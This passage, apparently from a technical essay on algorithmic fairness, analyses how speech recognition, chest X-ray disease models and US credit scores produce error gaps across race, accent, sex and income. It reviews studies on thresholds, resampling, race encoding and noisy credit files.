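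The difference between the two features may be smaller than it appears in the table. Mojarad and Tang checked the missing verbs by hand but used a program to label the consonants. On a sample of words, the program agreed with one human coder 64% of the time and with another 41%, while the two coders agreed with each other 60% of the time. Wrong labels shrink a measured effect. If a fifth of the words in each of two equally large categories were mislabeled, the measured difference would be only 60% of the true one.

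The scoring also affects the two features differently. The human transcripts keep the speaker's grammar, so a system that adds the missing verb and writes "they're almost alike" is marked wrong. In an eight-word utterance, one such error adds 12.5 points, about as much as the whole effect in the table. Much of that effect could come from systems adding verbs that the speaker left out, which would matter to a linguist but rarely to someone sending a text message. Mojarad and Tang didn't examine what the systems wrote at these points. But they found that systems more often got shortened words elsewhere in the utterance wrong when the verb was missing, so added verbs probably don't explain the whole effect.

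Recording quality could also contribute, because missing verbs were more common in some sets of interviews than in others, and the sets were recorded with different equipment. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that their models don't adjust for this.

Still, these results qualify the 2020 conclusion that grammar was not the cause. Comparing average perplexity or identical phrases could miss errors that occur only when a speaker uses a particular construction. But the 2020 snippets contained only about one grammatical feature per 94 words. If each caused two wrong words, grammar would add about 2 percentage points to the error rate, out of a gap of 16. Pronunciation features were seven times as common, and if each caused one wrong word, they would add about 7 points.

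These rough figures suggest that a missing verb can add more error per occurrence than a pronunciation difference, yet account for less of the average gap. Grammar could matter much more for someone who often leaves the verb out. Grammar and pronunciation together account for less than the full 16 points, so rhythm, region and recording quality may also contribute.

### Systems released since 2021

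Newer systems often use a single network for sounds and words, and their developers train them on far more speech. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether these changes have closed the error gaps between accents. They ran 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets. In each dataset they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the minority accent that had the highest average error rate.

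The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the eight datasets. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of them. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again with each of the last few releases. Some new systems were far worse than their predecessors on a minority accent, in one case by 65 points, while their results for standard accents changed much less.

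With only 16 systems, a trend needs a rank correlation of at least about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a slow improvement in the other six datasets. The speakers with minority accents either spoke English as a second language or came from other parts of the British Isles. The study found no reliable narrowing of the gap for these speakers, but it didn't measure the gap for African American English.

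*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives more direct figures on error rates by speaker ethnicity for nine speech recognition models. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for White speakers. The table shows five of the models.

| Word error rate | White | Black | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
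| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Whisper's small gap between Black and White speakers is less impressive than it looks, because its error rate was unusually high for White speakers, while it was only 3.3% for Asian speakers. Between wav2vec 2.0, the oldest model in the table, and Qwen3-ASR, the gap fell from 15 points to 6, but the ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates rose from 1.6 to 3.0. The newer model makes far fewer errors for Black speakers, but the error rate for White speakers fell by an even larger proportion.

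## Chest radiographs, where race is not an input but can be inferred

Models that detect disease in chest X-rays usually receive only the image, so, as in speech recognition, there is no race input to flip, scramble or omit. But a network can infer a patient's race from the X-ray and may use that information.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even for hospitals that had supplied no training images. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

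The team could not find where in the image the information was. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and disease labels alone with 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray usually predicted race almost as well as the whole image. The networks could still predict race after the team had filtered the images so heavily that its radiologists could no longer tell they were X-rays. An analyst therefore can't imitate an omission test by blanking out part of the image.

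Race was harder to infer from heart ultrasound. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on echocardiogram videos from a Los Angeles hospital. With the most informative view, the networks predicted sex well (0.84) but could barely tell White patients from others (0.59). Matching the groups on sex in the training data lowered the figure for race to 0.57.

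A drop of 0.02 is about what one would expect, because men made up 58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients, and a guess based on sex alone would score about 0.5 + (0.585 − 0.541)/2 = 0.52. The team then deliberately confounded the data until every White patient was male and every other patient was female. The AUROC for "race" rose to about 0.84 because the network was detecting sex. Predicting White race from diagnoses alone gave an AUROC of 0.62, so signs of illness in the videos could account for much of the network's remaining ability to predict race.

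Networks may not recognize race in X-rays the same way, since Gichoya and colleagues tested similar explanations and found that they fell far short of accounting for this ability. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, still attributes most of the ability to non-biological confounders, such as differences in how staff take the images. But Gichoya and colleagues found that race remained predictable within a single hospital and a single type of equipment, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

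### The dispute over underdiagnosis

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three large public collections of X-rays. Only MIMIC-CXR, from the same Boston hospital as the admissions study, included patients' race. They focused on the label "no finding", which means that an image's report mentions none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy.

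With one threshold for everyone, the Boston model was more likely to call sick patients healthy if they were Black, Hispanic, female, under 20 or insured by Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. It was also less likely to call healthy patients in these groups sick. The team argued that noise alone would have raised both kinds of error, and that the pattern was therefore consistent only with selective underdiagnosis.

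But a shared threshold can produce the same pattern, as it did for the few-positives group in the first section. Consistent with this, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also report that among patients the model labeled healthy, the share who were actually sick tended to be higher for men than for women and for older patients than for younger ones. This is the reverse of the gap in missed cases, and they attribute the reversal to differences in how common disease is across groups.

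Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the gap could come from at least three differences between the groups, in patient characteristics, disease prevalence and label accuracy. For example, in CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital, the age distribution differs between racial groups.

| Women whose X-ray has the label "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
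|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

The rate at which a model labels sick patients healthy is calculated only among the sick, so adding healthy people to a group doesn't change it. A difference in disease prevalence between groups can therefore produce a gap in this rate only if the model detects, say, that a patient is young and predicts disease less often as a result, or if the sick patients in one group have milder or less visible diseases.

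### Labels that are wrong more often in one group

Errors in the labels can hide a gap or create one. Suppose groups 0 and 1 each have 1,000 patients, 500 of them sick, and doctors miss the disease in 100 of group 1's sick patients. A perfect model classifies those 100 patients as sick, but their labels are "healthy". The model therefore appears to have false positives for 100 of the 600 patients recorded as healthy in group 1 (17%) and none in group 0. A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes matches every label and shows no gap, although it misses 20% of group 1's sick patients.

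This is why Bernhardt and colleagues object to training and testing on random parts of the same data. The labels are then about equally accurate in both sets, so if they are accurate enough to reveal underdiagnosis in the test set, the model can't have learned underdiagnosis from the training set. If they are less accurate than that, the measured gap can't be trusted.

In the example, though, the perfect model appears to call group 1 sick too often, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the affected groups were called healthy too often. So overlooked disease can't by itself explain their result if the model is otherwise fair.

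The software that reads radiologists' reports and assigns the labels adds its own errors. Its F1 score for "no finding", which combines the share of such labels that are right with the share of true cases found, was about 0.77 on Stanford reports but 0.54 on Boston ones, according to earlier comparisons with radiologists cited in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). For that study, a radiologist reread 1,200 Boston reports that the software had marked "no finding", about 200 from each combination of sex and ethnicity. The label errors varied with the models' performance gaps, and the study suggests these errors may explain the poor results for the oldest patients.

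The radiologist saw only the text, so this check finds the software's mistakes but not diseases the original doctor overlooked. It also covers only reports marked "no finding", so it misses healthy patients whom the software marked as sick.

### Resampling the test patients

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tried to remove some of these differences. They trained one network on the Boston collection and another on the Stanford collection, and chose a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled the test images with replacement so that each race was equally represented and had a similar mix of ages and diseases. The networks stayed the same, as in weighted evaluation.

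The table gives each rate before and after resampling. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"No finding", Stanford** | | | |
| Sick patients called healthy | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 79% → 80% | 80% → 79% | 84% → 81% |
| **"No finding", Boston** | | | |
| Sick patients called healthy | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
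| Healthy patients called healthy | 75% → 74% | 74% → 73% | 80% → 77% |
| **Pleural effusion, Stanford** | | | |
| Effusions detected | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |
| False alarms | 21% → 21% | 19% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| **Pleural effusion, Boston** | | | |
| Effusions detected | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |
| False alarms | 22% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

For the "no finding" label, resampling reduced the gap between Black and White patients in missed disease from 3 percentage points to zero at Stanford and from 6 to 1 in Boston. It hardly reduced the gap for effusion, which the models still detected at a rate 5 or 6 points lower in Black patients.

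Since prevalence alone can't change the share of sick patients called healthy, the "no finding" gap must have closed because of age or the mix of diseases among the sick. The mix did differ in the Boston test set, where 38% of the White patients' X-rays with a finding showed an effusion, compared with 26% of the Black patients'. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that effusions were less common among the patients their models wrongly called healthy, which suggests that effusions are relatively easy to see and that sick patients are harder to recognize in a group with fewer of them.

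Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, built a Boston test set with one X-ray per patient and about 35 examples of each label for each race. The racial gap in "no finding" errors remained, but they did not balance age, which may also matter.

The resampled figures look more precise than they are. At Stanford, the 95% interval for the share of healthy Black patients called healthy narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82% after resampling, although the original test set has only 312 such X-rays.

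Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's images. The gaps were much the same, and the team took this as a sign that the gaps came from the test patients and not from a bias each model had learned. That inference is weaker for effusion, which was less common in Black patients than in White patients in both training sets. Both networks could therefore have learned to predict it less often for Black patients.

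### How large a gap would using race produce?

A rough calculation shows what to expect if a network recognized race and adjusted its scores for how common effusion is in each group. Suppose the scores of patients with and without an effusion follow two bell curves of equal width, $d$ standard deviations apart. In the Boston training data, 27% of the White patients' X-rays and 16% of the Black patients' showed an effusion, and an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a $d$ of 1.81. A model that used this difference fully would in effect raise the threshold for Black patients by

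$$\frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{0.27/0.73}{0.16/0.84} \approx 0.37 \text{ standard deviations}$$

The next table compares the result with the actual rates on the original test patients. The last column comes from a network that Glocker and colleagues trained to predict race and sex as well as disease.

| Black patients, effusion | If the model used race fully | Disease-only network | Network also trained on race and sex |
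|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, detected | 75% | 79% | 74% |
| Boston, false alarms | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Stanford, detected | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| Stanford, false alarms | 15% | 16% | 15% |

The disease-only networks' gaps are most of the size that full use of race would produce, and the Boston gap widened when the network had to learn race. Smaller effusions or different labeling among Black patients could produce similar gaps, and the widening could partly be chance variation in training, because only one network of each kind was compared. Still, the figures make the use of race more plausible than Glocker and colleagues suggest in concluding that they found no strong evidence of it.

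The results for "no finding" suggest the opposite. By the same calculation, a Boston model that used race fully would call sick Black patients healthy about 10 percentage points more often. Resampling would not remove that difference, because every image would still contain the clue to race, but the gap that remained after resampling was 1 point.

### Why encoded does not mean used

A more direct approach is to test whether the network's features contain information about race. Features are the numbers that the earlier layers compute from each image, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them to get a disease score. For the test, an analyst freezes the earlier layers and replaces the last one with a new layer trained to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues had used this test on disease models and concluded that the models risked relying on race.

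Glocker and colleagues ran the test on four networks, using Stanford images.

| AUROC for recognizing race | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network never trained on X-rays did as well on this test as the networks trained to detect disease. So the test mainly shows that the information is in the image and remains after almost any processing. Passing it is no evidence that a model uses race, though failing it would be evidence that the model doesn't.

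A small example shows how a network can carry information without using it. Suppose it has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and computes

$$\text{disease score} = f_1 + f_2, \qquad \text{race score} = f_1 - f_2$$

The new last layer can predict race perfectly, but the disease score from the old last layer does not change along the direction in which race varies. If two patients are the same except that one has a higher $f_1$ and an equally lower $f_2$, they get different race scores but the same disease score.

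To see whether real networks behaved this way, Glocker and colleagues looked for the directions in which the features varied most. In the disease-only network, the main direction separated sick from healthy patients, and plots showed no obvious pattern by race. In the network also trained on race and sex, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. In both networks, the final effusion scores of Black patients differed significantly from those of White and Asian patients, even in the resampled test set, although the separate directions suggest that the disease score largely ignores race. The team warns that plots can miss weak associations.

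### Changing how strongly a network encodes the attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed an experiment that comes closer to an omission test. They add a second output that predicts the attribute, and use it during training to increase or decrease how much the shared features encode the attribute. Varying the direction and strength of this adjustment produces models that encode the attribute to different degrees. If the error gap is larger in models that encode the attribute more, the attribute is probably contributing to the gap.

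The team calls this contribution a shortcut if it widens the gap without improving predictions much. This definition matters for an attribute such as age, which can be a legitimate clue to disease.

They first checked the test on effusion and age, where they could manipulate the data. Each row of the table covers about 125 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that models encoding more about age always had larger error gaps.

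| Training data | Correlation between encoding of age and error gap |
|---|---|
| Patients with an effusion 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Original data (3 years older) | 0.22 |
| Ages balanced | −0.12 (not significant) |

The experiment also confirmed that a model can encode an attribute without necessarily relying on it. Among models that could predict age about equally well, to within roughly 9 years, error rates changed by an average of 47% per decade of life after training on the first dataset, but by 1.6% after training on the balanced one.

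For race, Brown and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart in the Stanford X-rays of Black and White patients. The correlation between how strongly a model encoded race and the size of its gap in errors was 0.47, and some models that encoded race less strongly had smaller gaps and were just as accurate. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that a disease model's errors depended on the race it had inferred. For a model that detected acne, they found no significant correlation between the gap and the encoding of age. Yet that model was much worse at finding acne in older people, and acne patients were on average 19 years younger than the others.

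The test indicates whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much of the gap the shortcut causes. It can also mislead. Suppressing race may remove features of body build or image quality that correlate with race, and the gap might shrink because those features are gone.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, also found that models encoding more about an attribute had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.71 for race gaps in detecting effusion and 0.59 for sex gaps in detecting collapsed lung. This is weaker evidence of cause than Brown and colleagues' experiment, because the training settings varied in general and not just the encoding, but it makes it less plausible that the encoding is always harmless.

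### 117 models at two hospitals

Several of these studies found that the race groups had different error rates but similar AUROCs. Sutariya and Petersen plotted the two error rates at every threshold and found nearly the same curve for Black and White patients, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on that curve for each group. They tested only one model and one label.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, checked whether this holds more widely. They took nine public image encoders, networks that turn an image into features, and kept their weights fixed. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, they fitted a logistic regression on the features, which gave 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of cases in a validation sample. As before, a false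 positive means that the model reports a disease the patient doesn't have.

They measured each gap as the difference between the highest and lowest race group. Chance alone makes such a difference larger than zero, so they needed to know how large. They drew 1,000 new samples of patients, always keeping all of a patient's images together. Write $\hat m_j$ for the measured value in group $j$ and $m^*_{jb}$ for its value in sample $b$. The gap expected from chance in that sample is

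$$\Delta_b = \max_j\,(m^*_{jb} - \hat m_j) - \min_j\,(m^*_{jb} - \hat m_j)$$

Subtracting $\hat m_j$ removes the real differences between groups and leaves only the sampling error. A gap is significant if very few of the 1,000 values are as large, after correcting for the number of models.

| Race groups within one hospital | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
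| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

When the team pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant AUROC gap. But all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and 77% of the Asian test patients came from Stanford, so comparing races also meant partly comparing the two hospitals.

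The groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed cases. In Boston, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Hispanic patients most often had the lowest false positive rate there, and Black patients did at Stanford. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms for about 13% of healthy Hispanic patients and 28% of healthy White patients. It detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are 1.13 standard deviations apart in the Hispanic group and 1.11 in the White group. So the models separated sick from healthy patients about equally well in the two groups, and the threshold was effectively stricter for Hispanic patients.

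The result for sex was similar. The AUROC gap was significant in only one of five collections, a Spanish one, where it appeared in 8 of 54 models, nearly all of them for detecting an enlarged heart. The gap in false positives was significant in 93 of the 117 models in Boston and 55 at Stanford. For age, however, 64 models also ranked patients of some ages significantly better than others.

### Radiograph views and age bands

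Race groups differ in age and in the direction of the X-ray. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back, whereas patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared race groups within each combination of X-ray direction and age band, then averaged the gaps.

| Compared within the same | Models with a significant racial gap in false positives | In AUROC |
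|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 of 117 | 0 |
| Hospital and view | 102 | 0 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 | 0 |
| Hospital, view and age band | 88 | 0 |

Accounting for both age and view leaves most of the significant gaps in place. Some of the decline from 114 to 88 may reflect smaller groups, which make any gap harder to detect. Accounting for age had a larger effect on insurance gaps. Medicare patients are mostly over 60, and when the team compared patients of similar age, the number of models with a significant insurance gap in false positives fell from 116 to 18.

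In Glocker and colleagues' study, the gap for "no finding" nearly vanished, which seems to conflict with this result. But that study also balanced disease, and Lotfinia and colleagues studied specific findings. Glocker and colleagues examined only one specific finding, effusion, and a gap remained there too.

The lack of any significant AUROC gap is less conclusive than it seems. In Boston, a typical model needed a gap of about 0.08 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. It needed a gap of 0.14 when patients were compared within the same hospital, view and age band. When the team added enough noise to one group's scores to produce a typical gap of 0.04, the test detected it only 25% of the time. A model could therefore rank patients noticeably less accurately in one group without the test finding a significant gap. The team states that a non-significant gap is not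 evidence of equal performance.

### Counting patients instead of images

The Boston test set contained about four images per patient. Treating these images as independent makes the results look more certain than they are, as it does with several speech snippets from one speaker.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured the exaggeration by shuffling race among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A sound test should then find a "significant" gap about 5% of the time. For false positive rates, resampling patients produced a significant gap 5.2% of the time, and counting images did so 52% of the time. For AUROC, the figures were 6.2% and 13.3%. An analyst who counts images is therefore more likely to report a spurious racial gap in false positive rates than in AUROC.

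The main result holds despite this problem because it came from resampled patients, but many earlier findings may not hold. When the team reanalyzed 21 published differences from chest X-ray studies with an approximate correction, 16 remained significant.

### Where the shift in scores comes from

If the groups have equal AUROCs but different error rates, the model's scores are probably higher overall in one group. The error gap is then less likely to come from the model being much worse at distinguishing patients with disease from those without it in one group, for example because it trained on too few patients from that group. This pattern doesn't show why the scores are higher.

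Suppose group 1's scores are 0.3 standard deviations higher than group 0's. In one case, disease is more common in group 1, and the model infers the group from the image and correctly raises its scores. In another, disease is equally common in both groups, but group 1's images come from a machine that affects their brightness in a way that raises the model's scores without indicating disease.

| | Group 0 | Group 1, more disease | Group 1, brighter images |
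|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 29% | 29% |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| True risk of a patient at the threshold | 22% | 22% | 15% |

The last two columns have the same ranking and the same two error rates, and differ only in the bottom row. A separate threshold for group 1 would correct a mistake in the case with brighter images, but in the case with more disease it would equalize the error rates by treating patients with the same risk differently. Yang and colleagues saw signs of that trade-off, since models with smaller racial gaps in "no finding" errors tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration.

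Lotfinia and colleagues compared ranking and error rates but not the risk at a given score, so their results fit either column. Checking calibration would help only if the labels are equally accurate in every group. If doctors overlook more disease in one group, the group's recorded risk is too low at every score, and a correct model will appear to overestimate that group's risk.

Their experiments with encoders make the encoder's training an unlikely source of the gap, but they don't rule out the final logistic regression. The median gap in false positives was 9.2 points with the public encoders, 9.6 with encoders trained on equal numbers of each race, and 9.3 with an untrained encoder that had random weights. In every case, the regression learned from the ordinary, unbalanced data. Glocker and colleagues could read race even from random features, so the regression could have picked up race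 with any of these encoders.

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, though they didn't test any method of changing it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already raised three objections to setting thresholds by group. The hospital would need to know each patient's race, which people report inconsistently. Subgroups such as young Hispanic women would often be too small for a reliable threshold. Equalizing the rate of missed disease across groups could leave a large gap in false alarms. A study by Lotter, which Lotfinia and colleagues cite, avoided the first two problems by setting a threshold for each X-ray view instead of each race, and this reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis.

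A correction made at one hospital may not work at another. Yang and colleagues tested models trained on Boston X-rays on X-rays from other sites, for 16 combinations of disease and attribute. For five of these combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites.

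## Credit scores, where the same records say less about some borrowers

The chest X-ray models seemed to rank patients about equally well in every race group, and the error gaps came mostly from where the shared threshold fell. US credit scores, by contrast, rank some groups of borrowers less accurately than others.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score that ranks people by their risk of falling behind on a loan. They linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to a marketing database. Credit files don't record race, so Blattner and Nelson inferred it from names and addresses and combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one group. They classified applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income.

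Rejected mortgage applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the team checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a rough substitute. Among approved applicants, only 42% of those who fell behind on another loan also fell behind on their mortgage, and the measure missed 65% of those who fell behind on their mortgage.

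The AUROC was 0.81 for minority applicants and 0.86 for other applicants. It was 0.79 for low-income applicants and 0.87 for those with higher incomes.

### Two borrowers with the same file

Suppose Ruth and Dana have identical credit files and both score 750. They belong to different groups, but true creditworthiness in each group averages 650 on the score's scale, with a standard deviation of 60. A score is true creditworthiness plus a random error. The error has a standard deviation of 30 in Ruth's group and 60 in Dana's, perhaps because people in Dana's group more often use lenders that don't report to the credit bureaus.

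If $\mu$ is the group's average, $\sigma$ the spread of true creditworthiness and $\tau$ the spread of the error, the best estimate for someone with score $s$ is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

| | Ruth | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 750 | 750 |
| Weight on the score | 80% | 50% |
| Best estimate of true creditworthiness | 730 | 700 |
| Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | 27 | 42 |
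| Chance that the true value is above 710 | 77% | 41% |

A lender that requires an estimate of 710 will approve Ruth and reject Dana, although there is a 41% chance that Dana is good enough. At a score of 550, the noise has the opposite effect, and the best estimates are 570 for someone in Ruth's group and 600 for someone in Dana's.

Matching on every entry in the file would pair Ruth with Dana, and the gap would remain. Omitting the group from the model doesn't remove the gap either. If the groups are equally large, a group-blind model gives both women an estimate of about 714, so both get the loan. But the model still ranks people within each group by their scores, so neither group's AUROC changes.

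This is a form of outcome shift, like the weak-test group in the first section. A plot of default against the score can help distinguish noise from a trait that makes everyone in one group riskier. Such a trait raises the group's whole line, while noise flattens it. Blattner and Nelson found flatter lines for minority and low-income applicants.

### Poor models or uninformative files

A badly fitted score could still produce a flatter line. To check this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 23% of them minority, using up to 219 variables from the credit files. The table shows the AUROC of their boosted trees. The VantageScore figures differ from those above because they come from this smaller sample.

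| | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| Separate models, equal group sizes | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.046 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.075 |
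| One model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Training a separate model for minority or low-income applicants did not help, whereas separate training had narrowed the gaps somewhat in the surgical study. One possible reason is that the shared model was already inferring applicants' group membership. Blattner and Nelson doubt this because logistic regression inferred it less accurately but benefited no more from separate training.

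Equal weighting is a weak test of whether the minority group was too small, because giving the same applicants more weight adds no information. The row with equal group sizes is a better test. Cutting the non-minority group from roughly 281,000 applicants to 84,000 lowered its AUROC by only 0.003, so a larger minority group probably wouldn't have helped much.

### Learning curves and added features

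That comparison is a learning curve with two points. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, which splits an error gap into differences in noise, bias and variance, uses full learning curves to estimate the parts. The analyst trains the model on larger and larger samples and fits a curve to the error in each group:

$$\text{error}_a(n) = \alpha_a\, n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records. The first term mostly reflects variance and shrinks as $n$ grows. The constant $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it contains the noise and any bias.

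The team trained a random forest on the Adult income data without sex as an input. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%.

| | Men | Women | Gap | Estimated gap with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners the model missed | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 points | about 4 points |
| Others it called high earners | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 points | about 8 points |

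More data of the same kind would therefore close about a third of the first gap and none of the second. The one-third estimate is rough because the women's miss rate has a margin of error of 6.4 points.

Noise is harder to measure on its own. One method estimates it from how often people with very similar records have different outcomes, and it put the unavoidable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. But about 30% of the men and 10% of the women earned over $50,000, so guessing that no woman did would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The gap in unavoidable error therefore doesn't show that the records are less informative about men.

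To find where the records are weak, the team compared error rates within subgroups. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The team suggests that the recorded variables explain less about the pay of women managers than that of men managers, and that finer job categories could help.

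Adding features is a more direct test for noise. In a model that predicted star ratings from the text of book reviews, errors were larger for books by women, which made up 18% of the data. Giving the model more words as features reduced the errors but not the gap. Adding more reviews of women's books did reduce the gap, so variance was more likely than noise to be its source.

The result was different for a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital notes. Its error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that more notes would not help. The team recommended adding laboratory results and fuller histories but did not test this.

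The estimated limits are less reliable than the measured part of a curve. The curves for the book reviews implied that, with enough data, the model would predict ratings almost perfectly. This is implausible because people who write similar reviews give different numbers of stars.

### What differs between the files

Since retraining did not help, Blattner and Nelson looked at the credit files. VantageScore's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. The researchers sorted the files into nine kinds by length, past defaults and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. Using a Kitagawa decomposition, they attributed 46% of the gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income to differences in how common each kind of file was.

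The table shows four of the nine kinds. A severe default means a payment at least 90 days late.

| | Non-minority: share | AUROC | Minority: share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file, no default | 15% | 0.83 | 14% | 0.75 |
| Thin file, severe default | 11% | 0.69 | 24% | 0.67 |
| Thick file with mortgage, no default | 25% | 0.82 | 11% | 0.79 |
| Thick file with mortgage, severe default | 10% | 0.76 | 12% | 0.74 |

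Blattner and Nelson's main example of the problem is thin files. Minority applicants more often had thin files with a severe default, but thin files without a default were about equally common in the two groups.

The unexplained half of the gap came mostly from files without any default. These files may leave out more about borrowers in one group, much as "no family history" left out more about patients in one group in the cancer data. Blattner and Nelson tested one version of this idea by adding records of payday loans, which the main credit bureaus don't usually receive, but the gap did not shrink. They also suggest that minority and low-income borrowers have less steady incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict.

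The results from separate training suggest another explanation. If the same file meant a different risk in each group, a model trained only on minority applicants should have predicted their outcomes better than the shared model did. But its mean squared error for them was 0.125, compared with 0.124 for the shared model. And when the outcome is either default or no default, two people with the same risk are equally hard to predict. Nine categories can't capture everything in 219 variables, so finer differences between the files may explain much of the remaining half. If so, most of the gap is covariate shift, and matching on the full file would remove it. Ruth and Dana's problem would then arise mainly when a lender sees only the score.

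### Noise or a narrow range of risk

A low AUROC can come from noisy records or from a group's true risks being close together, which makes people harder to rank even with good records. To separate these causes, Blattner and Nelson built a model of lenders who use the formula from the example above. They fitted it to approval rates, average scores and the relationship between scores and default.

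They also needed to know how well borrowers near the cut-off repay. Banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine their lending in poorer neighborhoods, so the team used those extra loans to estimate repayment. The estimates are imprecise. For low-income borrowers near the cut-off, the estimated default rate was 13.8%, with a standard error of 7.9 points.

The first two rows of the table are standard deviations on the model's risk scale, calculated from the published variances.

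| | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of true risk | 5.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Noise in the score | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Applicants approved | 54.5% | 37.4% | 53.5% | 35.7% |
| Approved if scores were equally precise | 54.5% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 36.5% |

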